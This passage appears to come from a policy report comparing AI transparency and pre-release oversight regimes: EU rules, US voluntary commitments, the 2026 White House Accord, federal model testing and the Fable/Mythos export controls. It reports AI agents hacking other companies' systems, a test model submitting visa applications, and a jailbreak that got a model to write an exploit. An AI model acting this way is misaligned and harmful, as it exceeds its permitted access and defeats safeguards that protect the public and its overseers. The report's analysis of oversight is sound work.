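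The Code applies earlier in a model's life than this definition suggests. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to stop development if they find the risks unacceptable. They also promise to report serious incidents within days, including those that happen during development. But the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, so a company could argue that it can't be fined for breaking a promise about something the Act doesn't cover.

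Regnier answered publicly that the Act is "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Virkkunen said that the Commission would take all necessary steps to make companies follow it. In these statements, neither of them explained why the Commission's powers would extend to a model still in testing, which is what the lawyers dispute.

Before a launch, the AI Office receives the notification about training, the forecasts in the Framework and, from companies with earlier models on the market, their six-month development plans. None of these contains test results for the new model. If a company uses that model internally for half a year, the AI Office may first read about the risks of that use when the model goes on sale.

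Earlier reporting would help only if the AI Office had people who could judge the reports. A Model Report may cover virology, computer security and machine learning, and companies compete hard for experts in all three. To provide expertise, the Commission has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, a year after the duties took effect. Outside advisers can help with difficult cases, but the AI Office still needs enough staff of its own to identify them.

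The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. When a company is testing or using an unreleased model, an employee may be the only person who can tell the AI Office about a problem.

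## US voluntary commitments, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Since 2023, the White House has asked leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments, some of which concern disclosure. In July 2023, companies agreed to share information with the public, governments and other companies, while under the September 2026 commitments the reports go to the companies' own boards.

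### The commitments of July 2023

Seven companies made the first commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The three-page document contained eight commitments, which the companies intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Most of the text is about testing, security and research. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, quote the parts that concern disclosure, which left a good deal open:

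| Promise | What it left undefined |
|---|---|
| "Work toward" sharing information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | Which agency should receive it, how soon, and how serious a risk had to be |
| Set up or join a forum on safety standards | Whether members had to tell each other anything, since the text says only that the forum "can" help them share information |
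| Publish each model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | How much detail was enough |
| Publish safety evaluations, as far as it is responsible to do so | Who decides what is responsible |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Whether researchers who probe a model are safe from lawsuits |

The document doesn't state what would count as keeping any of these promises. "Work toward" is especially weak, because a company can work toward sharing information for years without sharing any.

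The promises were also unclear about which models they covered. The July version applied to models more powerful overall than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company whose new model only matched GPT-4 therefore did not have to report to anyone. In September the White House changed the test to cover models more powerful than the company's own previous best. That brought in companies well behind the leaders, but it still left out any new model that fell short of its maker's best.

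### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine were American. The others included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China.

Each company was to publish a framework for managing severe risks and give more detail to trusted actors such as its home government. A government could then see information that might help an attacker if it were made public. These commitments set out who should receive what more clearly than the 2023 text did.

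The arrangement still depended on whom the company trusted. The "home government" also varies by signatory. Zhipu's home government is in Beijing, while a South Korean ministry worried about an American model had no particular claim to the details. And because a framework describes a company's general plans for dangerous models, a company could publish an excellent framework without disclosing anything about how its newest model performed in tests.

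The frameworks have lasted, however. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, calls them the core component of the Seoul commitments and has published technical reports on how to implement them. US state laws later required the largest developers to have such frameworks.

### Whether companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check of whether companies had met the commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one. They counted only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving one point for sufficient evidence and none otherwise. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their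 co-authors.

Companies scored an average of 53 percent on the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.

For disclosure, the individual indicators are more revealing than the totals:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
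| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Reports safety evaluations | 5 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company described what its model could do, which it would want to tell customers anyway, but only five published safety evaluations. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government confidential information through the consortium. The two companies that did share such information, OpenAI and Anthropic, had separate agreements that let the Institute test their models directly.

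Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score is 17 percent in the study's abstract and 23 percent in its results section, because the study gives the data company Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another. On either figure, most companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers. Withholding some details may be sensible, since a full description of a company's defences would help a thief. But each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

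A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company might have briefed officials every month and still scored zero for sharing information with the government.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for marking AI-made images and sound was 92 percent, but half the companies didn't develop image or sound models and so met the promise without doing anything. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers rewarded any constructive step, even if the company's other actions contradicted it.

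The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group scored higher because its companies already worked in ways that suited the commitments than because they tried harder.

The companies' own accounts didn't settle whether they had kept their promises. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing something beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without specifying that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better with a web page that lists the steps it has taken on each commitment. The page doesn't prove that those steps were adequate, but critics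 can use it to find what to check.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish about their main AI models, whether or not they promised to. It scores each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each, that cover how the company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The index is not fully independent of the study of the White House commitments, because the study used the index's method and the researchers Klyman and Bommasani worked on both.

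Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe a rise followed by a fall:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

Scores fell in 2025 partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators and "raise[d] the bar" for several old ones. The set of companies also changed. Scores rose in 2024 in part because the researchers asked companies to submit reports that year instead of relying on what was already public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

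Still, some companies did disclose less. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't. The drops in score also varied widely, with Amazon losing 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. A harder test might lower everyone's score, but it is unlikely to explain all of the difference between Amazon and Mistral.

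IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95 points, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions than users of free chatbots, which would mean that companies disclose this information partly to gain legitimacy in their market. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

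The 2025 edition was the first to include Chinese developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the middle group of seven, which averaged 36. Together with Meta, they averaged 30. Meta had lost 29 points, about half its earlier score, which left it with about 30. The two Chinese companies must therefore also have averaged about 30, below the leading American developers but well above xAI.

Alibaba's and DeepSeek's scores in Stanford CRFM's transparency index may understate what they would have disclosed if they had taken part fully. According to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, while the researchers compiled those for Alibaba, DeepSeek and four others, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The index also counts only public information,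 so a Chinese company gets no points for giving its test questions and list of blocked keywords to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

### What the scores can and cannot show

Indexes like these are useful for finding what no company publishes. In 2025 no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Companies also disclosed little about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. Bommasani and colleagues similarly found that the industry had not settled on any norms for transparency.

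A company's rank depends heavily on what researchers count. OpenAI came first of 16 in the study of the White House commitments, but in the 2025 index it came fifth of the six companies that had appeared in every edition. IBM got the highest score in the index's history, yet the White House study found no public evidence that it had met any of the three indicators on red-teaming. IBM may have published such evidence later, since the two studies cover different dates. But the results differ mainly because the White House study assesses specific promises, while the index covers the whole process of building and selling a model.

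Neither score measures safety. A company that openly describes a lightly tested model scores higher than one that tests its model carefully, finds that it helps people make weapons and publishes nothing. The index also gives one point for each indicator, so a fact about energy use can count as much as a fact about dangerous abilities. Both studies rely on the companies' own documents, which the researchers generally can't check against what happens inside the companies.

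### The White House Accord of September 2026

AI companies made their next White House commitments after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

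On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had proposed the Accord and circulated the draft, according to reports by Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the Accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

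The text takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys the most advanced models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what each one does:

| Layer | Task | Who receives its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. Cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack other systems | Board committee |
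| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal | Board committee |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Judge independently whether the controls work | Board committee |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three and ensure that the company fixes problems | Nobody specified |

The Accord had no timetable until December 3, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

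| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

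The deadlines come in a slightly odd order, because an auditor hired on December 31 may have to wait a month for the standards to judge the company by. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything. The wording for the committee is also weaker than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have it meet by January 31.

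### Who gets the auditor's report

Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's monitoring would miss a model copying itself to an outside server. The auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the fault. Under the Accord, the company doesn't have to tell the government, its customers or the public. The deadlines require companies to announce only the plan for technical controls, which they will publish before the first audit is likely to be complete.

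A board committee is still a useful recipient of disclosures, because it can order more tests, dismiss an executive or delay a launch. It could also hear about problems that managers would prefer to ignore. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard directly from the safety staff might have taken those warnings more seriously.

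A company's directors have commercial reasons to approve a launch, and people outside the company bear most of the harm if the directors are wrong. Directors may also lack the expertise to challenge a technical report. The outside auditor should help them do so, although the company chooses and hires the auditor. Bommasani and colleagues argue for independent checks of safety claims, and the value of these checks depends heavily on how independent they are. The published deadlines don't mention the auditor's qualifications, access to models or time for testing. The EU's Code of Practice addresses all three for outside evaluators, and the AI Office receives their available reports.

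The US government may still learn of some problems through the task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. In October, the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

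Such a system could support safety oversight well if officials get reports quickly and can act on them. But it would cover only incidents, and an auditor's finding that a safeguard is weak may not count as one until something goes wrong. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so the warning is currently the only basis for a company's duty to notify the task force.

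### The case for voluntary promises

Voluntary commitments can be agreed faster than laws can be passed. Zuckerberg raised the idea of the Accord at a state dinner about a week before it was signed, while California's disclosure law for advanced models took effect more than fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047. Models are already breaking into other companies' systems, so a modest agreement now may do more good than a better law in two years.

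Voluntary commitments are also flexible. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit an AI developer, and six companies each trying a different approach might find it sooner than a legislature would. Wang and colleagues point out that companies under a voluntary scheme can pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. A company can also apply the same practices across many countries, even if their laws differ.

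The best argument for the Accord may be that it could lead to law. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Zuckerberg both called the Accord only "a start". Such a change has some precedent, since the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul later became a legal duty in several US states. If the largest companies already have auditors, legislators will find it easier to require outside audits and will have less reason to believe a company that calls them impossible.

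Voluntary requests can also lead companies to disclose information. The 2024 transparency index had no legal force, but companies responded by publishing facts they had previously kept private. The 2025 results suggest that such gains can easily be lost.

### The case against

The most obvious objection to the Accord is that it sets no penalties for companies that break it and appoints no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't specify who would sit on it.

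The government can hurt a company badly even without a law on AI safety, as it showed in June 2026 when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Officials have also followed up on the Accord, which is more than the 2023 commitments provided for. But this pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, and officials could use it for state control as easily as for safety. Companies can't know in advance which failures officials will forgive, and the public can't know whether officials treat companies alike.

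Companies can also stay out, as Microsoft and Amazon did. That weakens the promises of those that sign, because a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that has promised nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that even a well-meaning company may find it hard to keep a promise that needs its suppliers and competitors to change too, and that a voluntary scheme is less likely than a law to get them all to change.

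Signing benefits a company immediately. Its leader appears beside the president as someone who takes safety seriously, and the company may escape stricter rules. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, before any of them had hired an auditor under the Accord. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. This is the main way the Accord could give companies legitimacy in the market at the expense of safety, and so far the public cannot tell whether a company that signed has changed anything.

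Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments define what counts as success, fit the kind of company that makes them, and let the public check the results. The Accord has dates, which the 2023 commitments lacked, and it applies to fewer companies. But it still doesn't define an adequate audit, and its commitments are the same for Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, as for OpenAI. To let the public check results, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after it signs, which under the Accord would be the end of March 2027. A few pages could name the auditor, describe what the auditor was allowed to examine, and state whether the company had fixed the faults, without giving useful information to an attacker.

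## US government access to models before release

Under the White House Accord, reports on a model's safety go to the developer's own board. Under separate arrangements, some federal officials receive the model itself before its public release and can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's results and samples.

### The reporting duty of 2023

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the federal government's first binding requirement for information about frontier models. It required reports but not access to the models. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect these reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

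Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders and who held their models' weights. They also had to report red-team test results and what they had done to make the models safer. Because this requirement covered planned training, officials could have learned of a dangerous model months before its release.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president make demands of industry. Neither issuing the order nor revoking it required a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois.

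### The CAISI testing agreements

The US government continued to test models directly after the change of president. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it in the Commerce Department. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, five developers now have voluntary testing agreements with CAISI.

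The Institute announced in 2024 that the first two agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The announcement didn't mention a minimum testing time or any power to stop a launch.

Before launching its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this work, together with that of Anthropic's own staff, took thousands of hours. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions about GPT-5.6. These accounts come from the companies or from unnamed sources, and don't include the testers' own findings.

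### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Some administration officials had already talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump eventually signed something milder. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, sets out a voluntary process:

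1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on passes that threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
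4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The length of the access period was disputed. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30-day period is close to the EU Code's example of 20 business days for outside evaluations, but it is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

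The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. An official who learns that a model can break into a certain kind of hospital software can therefore help get that software fixed, as well as act on the model.

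The classified tests measure only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not reach the threshold. CAISI might still test it under a separate agreement.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But another clause preserves the powers that other laws give federal agencies, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

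### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even inside the United States. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that a breach would have brought financial and civil penalties. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

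Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, according to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter didn't explain the concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

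In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it repeated the work with other models. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. An administration official gave Axios a broader reason for the controls, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. The official also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and Anthropic hadn't.

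US officials took part in testing Fable before its launch, so early access alone did not prevent the crisis. The testers may have missed the bypass, or they may have found similar ones and considered them minor. Their results would show which happened, but they are not public.

### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department first relaxed the controls on June 26, when it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days of controls, Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

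Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that praise covered the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why this bypass justified withdrawing the model.

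Lutnick's letter also set conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed, so Anthropic had to cooperate on future models to sell its current ones.

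Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and its staff will work alongside the testers. It will also notify the government of serious jailbreaks, share its reports on hackers with the government before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. This is much more disclosure than any federal rule requires, and officials could use it to find and fix weaknesses.

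The episode mixed safety oversight with state control. Repairing a safeguard protects people everywhere, but a ban on foreigners using the model does little to stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep a powerful tool from Chinese or Russian intelligence, or as a result of using a law written for exports.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

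OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

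OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and gave the government their names. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others. OpenAI also reported that the strongest version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but hadn't produced a complete working attack on its own.

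CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI met officials several times. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch, which followed the next day. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

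Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had made "many changes" during talks with the US government, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Officials may have tested a model, found problems and got them fixed, which could make this the best American example of safety oversight before a launch. The talks may instead have been a negotiation over who got the model first. Outsiders can't tell which without a concrete example of a change.

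### The framework that the White House won't publish

These events preceded the voluntary framework, which the White House completed by the order's deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies at a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and in a September report, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026):

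| Question | Reported answer |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Does it cover open models? | No |
| When do officials get the model? | Up to 30 days before release, preferably in a nearly final version |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several offices, not a single agency |
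| How do they protect it? | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Unknown, including whether allied governments can qualify |
| Must companies report incidents publicly? | The framework has no process for this |

The preference for nearly final models is sensible, because a developer may change an early version so much that officials' test results no longer apply. But the review, like China's filing and the EU's Model Report, may come months after a company has started using the model internally.

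Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models. The Chinese companies that make many of the best open models would probably not join a voluntary American review, but that doesn't explain why American open models are left out.

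Companies that have seen the framework may still be unsure what it requires. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". Officials also didn't let companies photograph or scan the final text, so the companies have to rely on memory.

### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner accepts that no single government step amounts to a licence but argues that together they do. The government sets a secret standard and helps decide who gets a model early. It used export controls to force one company's models off the market, and two weeks later a second company limited its launch at the government's request. Conner concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only.

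Conner also worries about how a president could use this power. The administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. It could delay one company's model while letting a competitor that the president's family had invested in go ahead, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. Conner doesn't claim that any of this has happened, but he points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to label a "supply chain risk".

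The administration says that developers decide when to release their models and that all testing and meetings are voluntary. This accurately describes the June order, which rules out licensing under the new process, but it doesn't cover the export controls. For 18 days, those controls required Anthropic to have a licence to let foreigners use two of its products.

The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. No law stopped OpenAI from launching on June 26. Axios' source also said OpenAI had been working with officials since before Anthropic's suspension, so it might have agreed to a slow release anyway. But Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request to pause and then lost access to its market, so OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by ignoring a similar request two weeks later.

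On this evidence, Conner is right about June and July. As with China's filing system, the wording of the rules suggests voluntary notification, but the government's conduct was closer to licensing. It is unclear whether this is still true, because the administration doesn't publish which models it has reviewed under the framework or what it asked developers to change.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic's position is fairly similar. On the day it lost access to its own market, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

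### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack the NSA fears most, and some tests may use unpatched software flaws. Even a list of trusted partners would help hackers choose whose accounts to steal. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, whose details governments keep secret.

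These arguments apply much less well to the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which office makes the decision, how long it has or how a company can object. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order classifies the tests but not the framework. A White House official replied that the administration wasn't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, which is not a security reason.

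The framework's secrecy also makes it harder for start-ups to compete with OpenAI, because they can't plan for a month of government testing without knowing whether their models will qualify. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

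Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government has also refused to produce key documents despite an agreement it made with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

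### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none is law. The AI publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much officials would learn and when:

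| Proposal | What officials would receive | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations of models | Set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | What they need to approve or refuse an advanced model before its release | Make release without approval illegal |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Direct knowledge from government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Make developers liable for harm from a model's unintended actions, and allow limits on how fast abilities grow |

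The FRONTIER Act began as a bill from two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which relied more on documents. Developers would have had to produce model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), plans for managing risk, independent audits and incident reports, and their duties would have depended on their size. The sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of rules that vary by state. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

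The MONITOR Act would openly create the licensing system that the administration denies having. Developers would know that they needed approval and from whom, which OpenAI did not know in June. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without first setting binding standards, so developers might again have to guess what officials would accept.

The SAFE AI Act would let officials see models earliest. Evaluators working inside a company could see a model while its engineers were still training it or using it internally, months before a 30-day review or an EU Model Report. They would need a lot of technical skill and enough independence not to start thinking like the company's staff.

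The bills are unlikely to pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the next Congress passed it in its first weeks, they would not start until the middle of 2028.

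## California's disclosure law and its successors in New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, though Congress has not yet done so. Since January 1, 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy much of SB 53 and take effect on January 1, 2027.

Many companies had already promised such plans in Seoul in 2024. The California legislature acknowledged this in the law's opening findings, but found that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls SB 53 an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can monitor and enforce.

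### Who has to disclose, and what

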